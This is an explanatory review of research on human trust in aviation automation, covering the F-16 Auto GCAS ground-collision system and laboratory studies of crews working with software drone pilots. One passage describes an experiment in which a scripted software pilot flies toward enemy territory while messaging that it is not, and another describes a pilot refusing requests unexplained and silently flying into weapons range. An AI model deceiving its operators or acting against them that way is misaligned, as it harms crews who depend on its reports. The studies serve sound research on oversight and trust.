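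Auto GCAS prevents what pilots call controlled flight into terrain, which means flying a working aircraft into the ground. This can happen when a fighter pilot passes out in a hard turn, loses the sense of which way is up, or concentrates so hard on a target that he stops watching his altitude. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes. The Air Force Research Laboratory has put them at roughly half of all F-16 losses, perhaps because it counted different aircraft or years. On either count, they make up a larger share of deaths than of losses, probably because pilots usually have time to eject after an engine failure but not when they do not know they are about to hit the ground.

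### From map to pull-up

Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the system works. In flight it repeats these steps in the background:

1. It uses the aircraft's navigation system to place the aircraft over a stored digital map of the terrain.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a standard recovery.
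3. It draws a profile of the ground around that path from the map.
4. It compares the path with the profile, and does nothing as long as the path clears the ground.
5. When the path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, so that the pilot feels five times his normal weight. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, he has the controls again.

The pilot does not have to do anything, although Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* notes that he can override the recovery.

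Engineers began developing Auto GCAS in 1984 on a research version of the F-16. The first version covered only part of the aircraft's range of speeds and maneuvers, and it judged danger using a radar altimeter, which measures the height above whatever is directly below. In the early 1990s, engineers added a digital map that let the system compare the flight path with the ground ahead. For more than a decade, the Air Force treated the system as support for other tests, never as a main line of research. American funding ran out in 1996, so the team looked for a foreign partner and found one in Sweden.

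### Why warnings were not enough

Terrain warnings had already prevented many crashes in aviation as a whole, but Niedober and colleagues argue that the warnings had reached their limit. They sounded so often without good reason that pilots turned them off. They also depended on the pilot to respond, but a pilot might be unconscious, misread the warning, or pull the wrong way.

In 2003 the defense secretary ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. A Pentagon safety council then studied how fighters could meet that goal and found that the rate of crashes into terrain had not changed, even though the services had kept adding ground-warning systems. It concluded that fighters could reach the goal only with Auto GCAS and provided $2.5 million to start the program that finished the research between 2008 and 2010.

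Auto GCAS faced cultural and budgetary obstacles as well as technical ones. Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, found that some people in the Air Force believed crashes into the ground "weed out the weak". On that view, good pilots don't fly into the ground, so they don't need a system to stop them. Combat equipment also tended to get funded ahead of safety equipment, so the system's supporters had to promote it as both.

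### Three rules, ranked

The designers followed three rules, in order of importance: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collision. The system must never endanger the pilot or the aircraft. It must not interfere with the mission, which in practice means that it must not take the controls when the pilot sees no need. Avoiding a collision ranks third, although it is the system's purpose.

The designers of Auto GCAS did not make preventing crashes its top priority, because pilots can turn the system off. A system that put preventing crashes first would pull up early whenever there was any doubt, and pilots attacking at low level would soon fly without it. The designers gave up a little protection to make pilots much more likely to keep the system on. Niedober and colleagues consider this ranking the basis of the system's success.

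### How late is late enough

In 1997 the team began flight tests to put a number on the rule against impeding the pilot. Test pilots flew at terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. Each then rated how anxious he had been at that moment. The rating showed whether he had pulled up sooner or later than he meant to.

Earlier work had defined a nuisance by height above the ground. The new tests defined it by time, which is more sensible because 500 feet is plenty in level flight but far too little in a steep dive. Each run has a last moment at which the aircraft's hardest possible recovery can still avoid the ground. The useful measure is how long before that moment the pilot chose to act.

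Pilots objected when a recovery began more than about 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Engineers call this interval the nuisance budget. Niedober and colleagues report that a single equation approximated the budget across conditions, and that the budget should be the same for every aircraft. A less agile aircraft has to start its recovery sooner, but the calculation of the last possible moment already accounts for that.

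The budget also allows for small errors in the map, the navigation system and the prediction of how the aircraft will respond. Engineers add a safety buffer for each, and the buffers together may not exceed 1.5 seconds. Koltai and colleagues describe the recovery as starting when 1.5 seconds remain. If Niedober and colleagues are right, 1.5 seconds is the maximum buffer, and the system can act later when its errors are small.

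A constructed example, based on simple physics rather than an F-16's real performance, shows how little room this leaves. A pilot passes out in a 30-degree dive at 450 knots, and the aircraft descends 380 feet every second. If rolling the wings level takes one second and the 5 g pull then takes three seconds to bring the nose up to the horizon, the aircraft loses 380 feet in the roll and 590 in the pull. The recovery must therefore start at least 970 feet above the ground. In the table, zero is when the aircraft would pass that height if nobody acted.

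| Seconds | Height with Auto GCAS | Height if nobody acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 1,730 ft | 1,730 ft | Last chance for a warning to save an alert pilot |
| −1.5 | 1,540 ft | 1,540 ft | Auto GCAS starts the roll |
| −0.5 | 1,160 ft | 1,160 ft | The wings are level and the pull begins |
| 0 | 985 ft | 970 ft | Last possible moment to start a recovery |
| +2.5 | 570 ft | Impact | The nose is level and the pilot has the controls |

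The first two rows show why no warning could have met the pilots' standard. Earlier research found that an alert pilot needs at least two seconds after a warning to begin a proper recovery. A warning that allows those two seconds comes half a second before pilots would accept it. If the warning comes only when pilots would accept it, the pilot in this dive starts to recover at 780 feet but needs 970 feet to complete the recovery. Niedober and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a ground warning free of nuisance alarms. The only way to act as late as pilots wanted was to remove the human reaction time.

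In this dive, the 1.5-second margin leaves 570 feet of clearance at the bottom, if the map and every other estimate are exact. In a 5-degree descent at the same speed, 1.5 seconds gives only about 100 feet, so small errors in the map matter much more.

### What made test pilots trust it

The Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded a study of the people who had built and tested the system. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) dates the study to 2012 to 2014, just before the system reached the squadrons. Nhut Ho, an engineering professor at California State University, Northridge, led it. Fifteen experimental test pilots completed an online questionnaire and then 20- to 60-minute interviews. All had flown with some version of the system at least once, and half had worked with it for 2.5 years or more. The researchers also watched test missions and joined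 the pilots at conferences, at meals and after work.

Test pilots judged Auto GCAS largely by how seldom it took the controls, and false alarms mattered most to them. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the pilots became much more accepting once the system had shown that it did not interfere. They said that it never pulled up before they would have done so themselves.

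The pilots also trusted the system because they had watched it recover the aircraft again and again in testing. The design goal was to prevent 98 percent of such crashes, a figure based on past accidents the system would have prevented, not on its performance in service.

Pilots learn to avoid hitting the ground by rolling wings level and pulling up hard, and engineers programmed Auto GCAS to do the same. The aircraft therefore does what the pilot would have done a moment later. A gentler or more unusual maneuver might have cleared the ground just as well, but the pilot would have had to work out whether the aircraft was avoiding a crash or malfunctioning.

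Pilots disagreed more about transparency. When the system predicts a possible collision, two arrowheads, called chevrons, appear at the sides of the head-up display, the glass in front of the pilot that shows flight information. They move toward each other and meet as the automatic recovery begins. Pilots liked seeing the recovery coming, and the chevrons give an alert pilot time to pull up first. But pilots can also use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they can fly. Pilots who test new equipment during development mostly wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who test it for use in combat mostly wanted them on.

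Some influences on trust had little to do with the system itself. Pilots who respected the engineers trusted it more before flying with it, and pilots were more willing to believe another pilot than a manager. Rumors reduced trust. Some people had heard that the system did not work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed carried it. Others believed they had flown with it when they had flown with a different system with a similar name.

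The pilots were also confident in their own ability. Nearly every one mentioned a colleague who had died by flying into the ground, and they agreed that the system would be good for the fighter community, but a number of them did not mention that it might save their own lives. Endsley noted that such confidence makes people less likely to rely on a machine. It is very hard to correct in this task because most pilots who overestimate themselves never find out.

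### Trust over time

Koltai and colleagues gave the test pilots a graph with the system's capability on one axis and their trust in it on the other. They asked the pilots to mark one point for when they first encountered the system and one for the present. A diagonal line marked trust that exactly matched capability. Eleven pilots completed the graph. They mostly began well below the line and ended slightly below it.

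Fifteen engineers filled in a questionnaire and 12 gave interviews. Their trust changed in the same direction, and as a group they also ended a little short of full trust. Both professions called this "healthy skepticism" and regarded it as part of the job. The engineers, who do not fly the aircraft, said they trusted the system only after their own tests had shown that it worked.

The graph is weaker evidence of calibrated trust than it appears. Pilots marked both points in one sitting, so they marked the starting point from memory, which later good experience may have influenced. The capability axis also recorded what pilots thought the system could do, not what it could actually do, so a pilot who overestimated the system and trusted it accordingly would still have marked a point on the diagonal.

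The researchers also used a ten-level scale of automation, from a person doing the whole job to a computer that does everything and decides whether to tell anyone. Nearly two-thirds of the pilots chose level 7, where the computer does the whole job and then always tells the person what it did. The pilots with the least experience of the system gave the lowest ratings. Experience may have raised pilots' trust, but pilots who liked the system may also have spent longer working on it. The researchers warn that their participants had helped develop the system and may have been biased in its favor.

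### From test pilots to squadrons

Squadron pilots had no such stake in Auto GCAS. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a slide deck the Air Force cleared for release in 2017, describes "fierce resistance from the pilot community" to it despite the lives it could save. AFRL therefore studied the system in service, and its researchers planned to spend four years visiting F-16 units, starting with bases in Utah, Alaska, Italy, South Korea and South Carolina and several Air National Guard bases. According to AFRL slides hosted by the National Academies, the study ran from 2015 through 2018 and sampled about 500 F-16 pilots. AFRL also sampled about 70 F-22 pilots at the request of Air Combat Command, which runs the fighter force. The same program asked pilots what they thought of future drone wingmen.

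*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year's results. The researchers interviewed F-16 pilots about how their opinions of the system had formed and changed, how well they understood it, what stories they had heard about it and whether it had affected their flying. Pilots generally received it well. The researchers judged their trust appropriate and their skepticism, which the test pilots had shared, healthy.

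When the system went wrong, pilots tended to blame the hardware. That probably protected their trust, since a pilot who blames a bad sensor on one aircraft has no reason to doubt the software on the others. But that trust may not be justified, because a sensor fault is as dangerous as a software fault to a pilot who is about to hit the ground.

Pilots also told the interviewers that an activation did not harm a pilot's reputation, which the researchers had not expected. Some people in the profession thought that these crashes removed weak pilots, so pilots could easily have been embarrassed to need the system. They would then have had a reason to turn it off that was unrelated to its reliability.

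An early online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots found that their trust in Auto GCAS depended on the human factors of its design, what they had learned about it and their situation, much as in earlier laboratory research. Only about 12 percent had ever experienced an activation, so most based their trust or distrust on briefings, other pilots' stories and head-up display video.

The 12 percent also shows that activations are far more common than saves. About 17 pilots in one sample had experienced an activation, while in 2017 the ASASI slides listed only four confirmed saves in the whole fleet. Some of the other activations may have been nuisances, and in some the pilot may have been about to pull up anyway. False activations do little damage if they are rare and resemble the pilot's own maneuver, but they are why AFRL kept checking for interference after the system entered service.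 Giardina quotes Lyons as saying that his team tried to find out if and when the system interfered and told the people who could improve it.

### The count of saves

Auto GCAS made its first save over Syria, which became public in February 2015. In Ho and colleagues' interviews, stories of such saves were one of the things that raised trust. In another save, a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out during a high-speed maneuver. The system rolled the F-16 upright and began to pull up, and the student regained consciousness and pulled harder. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with AFRL and NASA, has published the head-up display video.

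Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes how engineers and test pilots who had worked on Auto GCAS met an allied pilot who had lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training maneuver and survived because of the system. O'Sullivan, who had seen the system act, told the U.S. Air Force, "It does what it's supposed to and it works."

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably because it updated its figure after one more save. An earlier Lockheed Martin post, which Defence Blog reproduced, gave 9 aircraft and 10 pilots in May 2020. All three counts have one more pilot than aircraft, possibly because one of the F-16s had two people on board.

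The latest published total is 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved, but it is probably out of date. The system saved about 1.6 aircraft a year between September 2014 and May 2020. At that rate, the total would be about 19 by the end of 2026, so either the published count is several years old or saves have become rarer. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), a May account of maintenance crews in New Mexico, describes the F-16 system as still being expanded and upgraded but gives no new total.

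Both organizations that publish totals of saves helped to build the system, and counting a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. The system's design makes that judgment more credible than most judgments about what would have happened. The system acts no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a crash can be avoided, and even an alert pilot needs two seconds to respond to a warning, so a pilot who had not yet noticed the danger when it acted would almost certainly have hit the ground.

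Auto GCAS performed well enough to be extended to the F-35. Lockheed Martin and the F-35 program office finished testing it on that aircraft in 2018, and installation on the Air Force's version, the F-35A, began seven years earlier than planned, according to Fliegerweb's *Auto-GCAS für F-35*. The program office expects the system to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet. Lockheed Martin and AFRL have also combined it with a similar system that prevents midair collisions.

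In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the Navy would begin installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers. Israel is buying the system for its F-16s for tens of millions of dollars, Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported on December 2, 2026. Taiwan's air force pressed the United States to speed up installation after one of its F-16s disappeared on a night mission in January 2026. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that the older Taiwanese jets have analog flight controls and need new wiring, structural work and a special computer, which may take until 2028. It is unclear whether the system could have saved the pilot, because he had reported a failure of the computer that showed him his height and flight path.

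Air forces have asked for Auto GCAS, a big change from the resistance it met before it entered service. However, an air force's request does not necessarily mean that its pilots trust the system.

### Switched off, or flown lower

Undertrust in this system means leaving it off, which AFRL found some F-16 units doing in the first year of its surveys. Those units may have had reasons other than distrust, such as a known fault or an order, but the effect on the crew is the same. A pilot who passes out in a dive with the system off dies, while the drawback of leaving it on is an occasional early pull-up. Few Air Force machines have such a large difference between the harm from trusting too little and the harm from trusting too much. According to AFRL's slides, researchers took their results to the engineers, who used them to improve the system.

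A pilot who overtrusts the system, believing that it will always save him, may attack lower or turn harder than he otherwise would, using a safety device as a combat tool. The designers intended pilots to fly exactly as they had before.

There is limited evidence that Auto GCAS changed how pilots flew. Three of the 15 test pilots said that having the system would change how pilots fly, and two of those three had long experience with it and had been able to watch others. One said he had flown lower, and more comfortably, because of it. In the squadrons, Ho and colleagues found, again unexpectedly, that the chevrons could change how pilots flew. All of this evidence comes from interviews. A proper test would be the simulator experiment that Koltai and colleagues proposed, which would give chevrons to some pilots and not to others and compare how low they flew.

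Suppose, as another constructed example, that the system prevents 98 percent of crashes into terrain. Pilots would have to get into 50 times as many near-crashes to lose as many aircraft as they did without it. If it prevented only 90 percent, they would have to get into ten times as many. A modest change in how they fly would therefore leave most of the benefit intact. The 98 percent figure is the weak point of this estimate, because it comes from past accidents, in which the pilots did not have the system to rely on. The system might not do as well when pilots deliberately skim a ridge with the chevrons almost touching, because an error in the map matters most there.

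### One maneuver and many choices

Auto GCAS shows that fighter pilots will accept a machine that takes control away from them, which was far from certain when the program began. The engineers had pilots fly at mountains, measured when each one acted, and built the system around those measurements instead of asking pilots how much automation they would tolerate. Designers of a drone wingman could use a similar method, for instance by recording how close to a threat pilots fly before they turn away.

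The same approach may not give as neat an answer for drones. A single equation fitted the comfort limits of pilots heading for the ground because they all wanted to avoid it and had only a few sensible ways to do so. Two good pilots may attack the same radar site from different directions, or disagree about whether to attack it at all. There may be no moment for a drone to break formation that every pilot would consider right.

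The familiar maneuver is hard to carry over to machines that choose their own tactics, for a similar reason. Auto GCAS always flies the same recovery, so by most definitions its escape maneuver is automation, though Lockheed Martin's program manager, Ed Griffin, calls the system "the leading edge of autonomy" for crewed aircraft. A machine that chooses its own tactics is attractive partly because it may find moves that a pilot would not. A pilot watching such a move has to decide whether it is clever or wrong, a judgment he doesn't have to make when Auto GCAS flies its standard 5 g pull.

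Auto GCAS also mostly avoids Dahm's problem of having too many states to test. It has one decision to make, which depends mainly on the aircraft's position, speed and attitude and the shape of the ground. Engineers could replay old accidents through it and count how many it would have prevented. Afterward, everyone can agree on whether it was right. A drone's choice of target depends on far more, including enemy deception, and people usually can't find out what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

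The studies do not link each pilot's trust to that pilot's results. The researchers learned about trust from interviews and questionnaires, while the saves came from individual flights. Trust probably matters because pilots who accept the system leave it on, and it can save only those who do. With a machine that pilots direct for hours, trust would also affect which tasks they hand over and how closely they watch it, and a good record of saves is little help in predicting either.

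## Drone and surveillance crews with a software pilot

Auto GCAS takes the controls for a few seconds, but a software pilot in a crew works with people for hours. They have to give it information, ask it questions and decide whether to believe its answers, so distrust can do harm in small ways, such as when nobody bothers to send a message. Much of the evidence comes from Arizona State University, where the software flies a simulated drone for a crew on the ground, and Georgia Tech, where it flies the aircraft that its human partner is sitting in.

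### A Predator crew in the laboratory

The Arizona State simulator models the ground station of the Predator, a drone the Air Force used for reconnaissance. Three crew members sit at separate workstations and communicate by text chat. They photograph targets along a route, and each target takes the same steps:

1. The navigator sends the pilot the next waypoint, with its limits on altitude and airspeed and the radius within which the crew can photograph the target.
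2. The pilot flies there and agrees on an altitude and airspeed with the photographer, whose camera settings depend on them.
3. The photographer takes the picture, checks it and tells the others whether it is good. If it isn't, they try again.

Each crew member has information the others need, so one person who stops sharing it slows the whole crew. The crew's mission score starts at 1,000 and falls with missed targets, time spent in warning or alarm states and, most heavily, a low rate of good photographs. Each target has a separate score, which also starts at 1,000 and loses a point for every second the drone spends inside the radius and 200 points for a missed photograph. A crew that gets the photograph in two minutes scores 880, and one that gives up without it after 400 seconds scores 400.

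In the synthetic teammate project (final report: Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016, *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*), researchers used a computer model of human thinking as the pilot of a simulated drone. The model could fly the drone and chat in restricted English. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared crews whose pilot was the software, an ordinary human, or an expert who always passed on information at the right moment. Crews with the software performed about as well as ordinary all-human crews, but they communicated and coordinated less well.

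People who flew with the software also picked up its habits. They shared less information with everyone, including each other, and adapted less well when something changed, while people who flew with the expert shared more. The researchers attribute this to the software's limited language, not to its being a machine. A team with a software pilot may therefore score similarly on routine targets but do worse when something goes wrong. The later experiments deliberately introduced problems.

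### The 2019 trust study

The main study of trust on this simulator is *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019). A trained experimenter in another room played the software pilot, typing messages from a script with a limited vocabulary, while the participants believed they were working with a computer. This approach, called the Wizard of Oz method, let the researchers choose exactly when and how the pilot would fail without having to build software that failed on cue.

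The participants were 44 students aged 18 to 36, who worked in pairs as navigator and photographer, making 22 crews. Each crew attended two sessions of six or seven hours, a week or two apart, and flew four missions in the first and six in the second. A mission lasted up to 40 minutes and had 11 or 12 targets. After missions 4 and 10, the participants answered 25 questions about how much they trusted the pilot and each other.

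From mission 2 onward, the researchers introduced failures, and a crew had about 400 seconds to overcome most of them. In an automation failure, a display lost its flight information, and somebody had to pass on the missing numbers from another screen. In an autonomy failure, the pilot misunderstood a message or did not anticipate what the crew needed, and the others had to keep sending the right information until it responded. In the last ten minutes of mission 10, the researchers simulated a cyberattack in which the pilot flew toward enemy territory while sending messages that it was not going there. The navigator or photographer had to notice and alert an intelligence contact by chat.

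Crews overcame about 65 percent of the automation failures and 64 percent of the autonomy failures, but only 41 percent of crews dealt with the cyberattack. The cyberattack was the study's best test of overtrust because the software pilot's messages contradicted its course. Thirteen crews failed the test, although trainers had pointed out the forbidden waypoint to the navigators beforehand. The survey suggests that these crews were not especially trusting as a group. Participants on average agreed strongly (4.18 out of 5) that they wished they had a good way to monitor the pilot, but this wariness did not make them watch the map.

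To relate trust to performance, McNeese and colleagues used a clustering method to sort the crews into low, medium and high performers by mission score, target score and failures overcome. They left out two crews that had scored well but overcome few failures. The groups differed in their answers to six survey questions.

| Statement, on a scale of 1 to 5 | Low performers | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
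| I would tell the software pilot about my mistakes | 3.31 | 4.35 | 3.79 |
| I wish I could keep an eye on my human teammate | 4.00 | 3.40 | 2.50 |
| I would not let my human teammate influence things that matter to me | 3.50 | 2.88 | 2.58 |
| I would tell my human teammate about my mistakes | 3.50 | 4.30 | 4.33 |
| I would share an unpopular opinion with my human teammate | 3.25 | 4.05 | 3.83 |
| I would speak freely about a problem I had partly caused | 3.81 | 4.60 | 4.13 |

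The researchers report that low-performing crews trusted the pilot less than medium and high performers did, but the statistics support a narrower claim. Averaged over all the questions, trust did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.715). The pattern of answers across questions did differ (*p* = 0.002), but only the first row of the table concerns the pilot, and there only the low and medium groups differ significantly, with high performers in between. That row is about admitting a mistake to the software, which is an odd measure of whether someone trusts it to fly.

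Trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 after the first session to 3.54 after the second. The overall effect of session was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.051) and did not differ between the groups. High-performing crews also enjoyed working with the pilot less over time, and found it less like talking to a real person.

The weaker crews' distrust of their human teammates is better supported, since five of the six questions concern it. The researchers attribute it to both low and medium performers, but it appears mostly in the low group. Medium performers wanted to keep an eye on a teammate more than high performers did, but on the other four questions they were about as trusting as high performers or more so.

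Two problems weaken all of these results. Comparing three groups on 25 questions takes 75 comparisons, and about four of those would look significant by chance alone. The paper also says once that 1 on the answer scale means "strongly agree" and once that it means "strongly disagree", and the findings make sense only if it means "strongly disagree".

### Did distrust hurt the weaker crews?

McNeese and colleagues acknowledge that grouping crews by performance leaves open whether distrust led to poor performance or resulted from it. After each mission, participants saw their own scores next to the average of all earlier crews. A struggling crew therefore knew it was doing badly well before it filled in a trust survey, and may have come to distrust the pilot as a result.

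Poor communication could also have caused both the low trust and the poor performance. Two crew members who pass on information late will photograph fewer targets and get annoyed with each other. They will also find the software pilot less useful, because it is waiting for information they haven't sent. This would explain why the weakest crews were wary of their human teammates as well as the software.

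The study avoids the most obvious form of the reliability confound because every crew's pilot followed the same script. But the pilot recovered when a crew kept resending the right altitude, and it failed for the full 400 seconds when a crew gave up. Better crews therefore had, in effect, a more reliable pilot as a result of their own actions.

The fall in trust is easier to explain. By the first survey, the pilot had failed about three times in four missions. By the second, it had failed about six more times and had just tried to fly the drone into enemy territory, so a crew with well-calibrated trust should have lost some. But there was no comparison group whose pilot never failed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from the failures and how much from six more missions of text chat.

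The journal version, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2021), *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*, repeats the findings and concludes that "trust is important for team performance", a stronger claim than the study's design supports. The findings also may not apply to Air Force crews, who train together for months, because the participants were students with an hour of training and nothing at risk. Military crews might routinely check a pilot's course however much they trusted the pilot.

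### What the crews' messages showed

*Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2021) reexamined the same 22 crews. It used factor analysis, which groups questions that people answer in similar ways, to separate trust in the software pilot from willingness to be vulnerable to the human teammate. Trust in the pilot fell between the sessions (*p* = 0.033), while willingness to be vulnerable to the teammate hardly changed (*p* = 0.887). This is some evidence that the pilot's failures caused the drop, since tiredness or boredom would probably have lowered both measures.

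Trust in the pilot explained about 12 percent of the variation in how often crews recovered from the pilot's failures, but it did not help predict recovery from display failures. The 12 percent figure is higher than warranted because the calculation treated two crewmates' answers as independent although they shared one recovery score.

The researchers also recorded, minute by minute, whether each crew member had sent a message, and looked for repeating patterns. These patterns explained 28 percent of the variation in recovery from the software pilot's failures, more than twice as much as trust did. Crews whose members were often active at the same times trusted the pilot more but recovered from its failures less often. Crews that settled into a long, steady pattern recovered more often but trusted the pilot less.

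The researchers' explanation is that people who kept repeating a correct altitude until the confused software pilot obeyed got the photograph, and in the process learned how unreliable the pilot was. If so, low trust was partly a result of doing the job well. Demir and colleagues also cite an analysis by Grimm and others in which trust and reliance stayed about level in low-performing crews and fell in high-performing ones. Lematta (2019), in a thesis on a ten-mission experiment of the same design, found that high-performing crews varied their interactions more.

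### Training for trust and training for talk

The next experiment on the simulator varied the crews' training instead of sorting crews by their results afterward, so it gives much better evidence about cause. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) reports on 30 new crews, each made up of two participants and a pretend software pilot. Each crew flew five missions in a single day. Ten crews received ordinary training, and the other 20 received one of two variations on it.

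Calibration training focused on trust. Its slides described the pilot as still in development and prone to mistakes, and advised crews to be persistent. During the practice mission the pilot was slow to answer, and a researcher suggested sending the message again because the pilot might be malfunctioning. Coordination training focused on communication and did not mention trust. In its practice mission, the pilot sent or asked for information after 20 seconds instead of 60, to get the other crew members into the habit of sharing early. In the five missions that counted, the pilot went back to its normal script for all crews.

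Calibration training protected crews' trust in the software pilot. After the last mission, crews with this training agreed more with the statement "I trusted the pilot" than crews with ordinary training (*p* = 0.002) or coordination training (*p* = 0.049). But they did not recover from the pilot's failures more often than crews with ordinary training, and they did not photograph targets significantly more efficiently.

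Crews trained in coordination overcame more of the pilot's failures than the ordinary crews (*p* = 0.024) and handled targets more efficiently (*p* = 0.007), although their lead in efficiency over the calibration crews could have been chance. They also volunteered more information for each request they made. By the end, they trusted the pilot no more than the ordinary crews did. Neither kind of training helped with display failures, which required crews to find new routes for information, something neither group had practiced.

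The trust result depends on a single question, and the three groups did not differ significantly on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence. It is also unclear whether the trust preserved by warning people about failures matched the pilot's reliability. The pilot failed on the same schedule for everyone, and no formula converts a failure rate into the right number on a five-point scale. The warning may have made people's trust more accurate, or it may have made them more forgiving.

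Johnson and colleagues offer a good reason why trust made so little difference to the scores. Only the software pilot could fly the drone, so a crew that distrusted the pilot could either keep asking or give up. Trust would matter more to a crew that could take the controls, send another aircraft or check the pilot's position with a second sensor. The simulator is therefore useful for studying how crews communicate with a software pilot, but poorly suited to studying how they decide whether to rely on it.

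### An analyst aboard an aircraft that flies itself

In Georgia Tech's experiments, the human partner has more say over where the aircraft goes and more at stake. In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues expect that small autonomous aircraft will one day carry non-pilot analysts on surveillance missions, for instance when the satellite links that remote crews need are down.

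Participants sat in a mock-up cabin with a view of the sea off San Diego and looked for enemy ships among fishing boats and freighters. They had to get close enough to identify each ship without coming within range of enemy weapons. Thirty people took part, and the analysis covers 27, of whom 22 had no flying experience. Each flew eight scenarios, which paired each of four versions of the software pilot with a light task (10 slow ships) and a heavy one (20 faster ships).

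The simplest software pilot flew a search pattern and went wherever the analyst clicked. A "collaborative" version could reject a click without explanation. A third version steered around enemy weapons by itself but otherwise followed the analyst's clicks. The fourth could suggest a better search pattern for the analyst to accept or reject.

The researchers found no significant relationship between trust and either mission length or aircraft damage. This is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because with 27 people a correlation must reach about 0.38 to be significant, and most links between trust and behavior in earlier research are weaker than that. The type of pilot did affect frustration (*p* = 0.0005), which was highest with the version that refused requests. Participants said afterward that the lack of explanations bothered them most. In slides from the same project, Agbeyibor,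 Ruia and colleagues' *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*, the pilot that avoided weapons is the clear favorite, because people kept authority over the route while getting help avoiding danger.

Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, compare that favorite with the simplest pilot in detail, apparently using the same sessions. For each enemy ship, the software computes *h*, the squared distance to the ship minus the squared range of its weapons, which is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the edge of the danger zone. It then picks the course closest to the one the analyst wants, on the condition that

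*dh*/*dt* ≥ −α(*h*)

for every ship, where α is a function that equals zero when *h* does. The nearer the aircraft gets to the edge, the more slowly the software lets it approach, and at the edge it may not go any closer.

With the heavy task, this pilot reduced damage, but missions took longer. Results also varied less between participants: the middle half spanned 0.057 on a combined score from 0 to 1, compared with 0.163 for the simplest pilot. A commander who has to staff such aircraft with new recruits might value that consistency more than a higher average.

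Participants seemed to have less situation awareness with the pilot that avoided weapons. Under the heavy task, 44.4 percent correctly answered a question about the scene after flying with that pilot, compared with 70.3 percent after flying with the simplest one. The difference amounts to seven people answering one question each, and the questions may not have been equally hard. The paper's example question for the simplest pilot is how many red targets appeared, while its example for the other is which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. Eye tracking found no change in how much people looked at the control station, so if their awareness did fall, it wasn't because they had looked away.

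When danger zones overlapped, sometimes no course satisfied the condition for every ship. The software then flew on into the weapons' range without warning participants, and those who did not step in took damage. The researchers reasonably call this overreliance, but an analyst with 20 ships to identify had little chance of noticing a failure that the display did not flag.

People who went through such a failure said they trusted the software pilot less afterward. Most participants said that in real life they would let it navigate in open areas but not close to enemy ships. That is a sensible distinction, and much closer to calibrated trust than a single overall rating would be. But some of them learned this only after their aircraft was damaged, and in service they would be on board. Auto GCAS has an easier task because the ground, unlike enemy ships, does not move or close in from several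 sides.

The project's later work aims to avoid learning that way. Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Richard Agbeyibor*, a dissertation announcement from November 2025, describes a version of the software pilot that adjusts its safety margins to how much attention the analyst is paying, and reports that this made flights safer without making missions less efficient. In another experiment, a software pilot that showed more of its plans and reasoning improved both performance and how smoothly the team worked together. Joseph Lyons of AFRL sat on the dissertation committee.

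### What to tell people about the machine

The same laboratory has also tested whether explaining the software to people before the mission helps. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 participants each flew one simulated aircraft while software flew another. Each pair had four minutes to identify ships and then the ships' weapons, which required flying within the weapons' range. The software's aircraft could survive more damage, so it made sense to send it to identify the weapons.

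Twenty participants first read a six-page document on how the software chose its targets and what it did well and badly. Another 20 flew a practice round with it, and the remaining 20 learned only how to give it commands. Average scores over the next four rounds were almost identical, at 1,287, 1,295 and 1,275 respectively.

The briefings did change how people used the software. Both briefed groups gave it the dangerous work more often than the uninformed group, especially in the first two rounds, but the uninformed group was catching up by the last two. The briefings taught people early what they would soon have learned anyway. That hardly matters in four-minute rounds, but the first few minutes of a real mission may be the most important.

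Many people who read the document, however, left all the risk to the software and settled for a safe score of about 1,300. Higher scores required finishing early, which the software could not do alone, so the person also had to take some risk. People who had practiced were more willing to leave the software in its fully automatic mode. Six people in the other two groups said they avoided that mode because they did not understand it and did not want to experiment when the score counted. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining the document with practice and some free experimentation.

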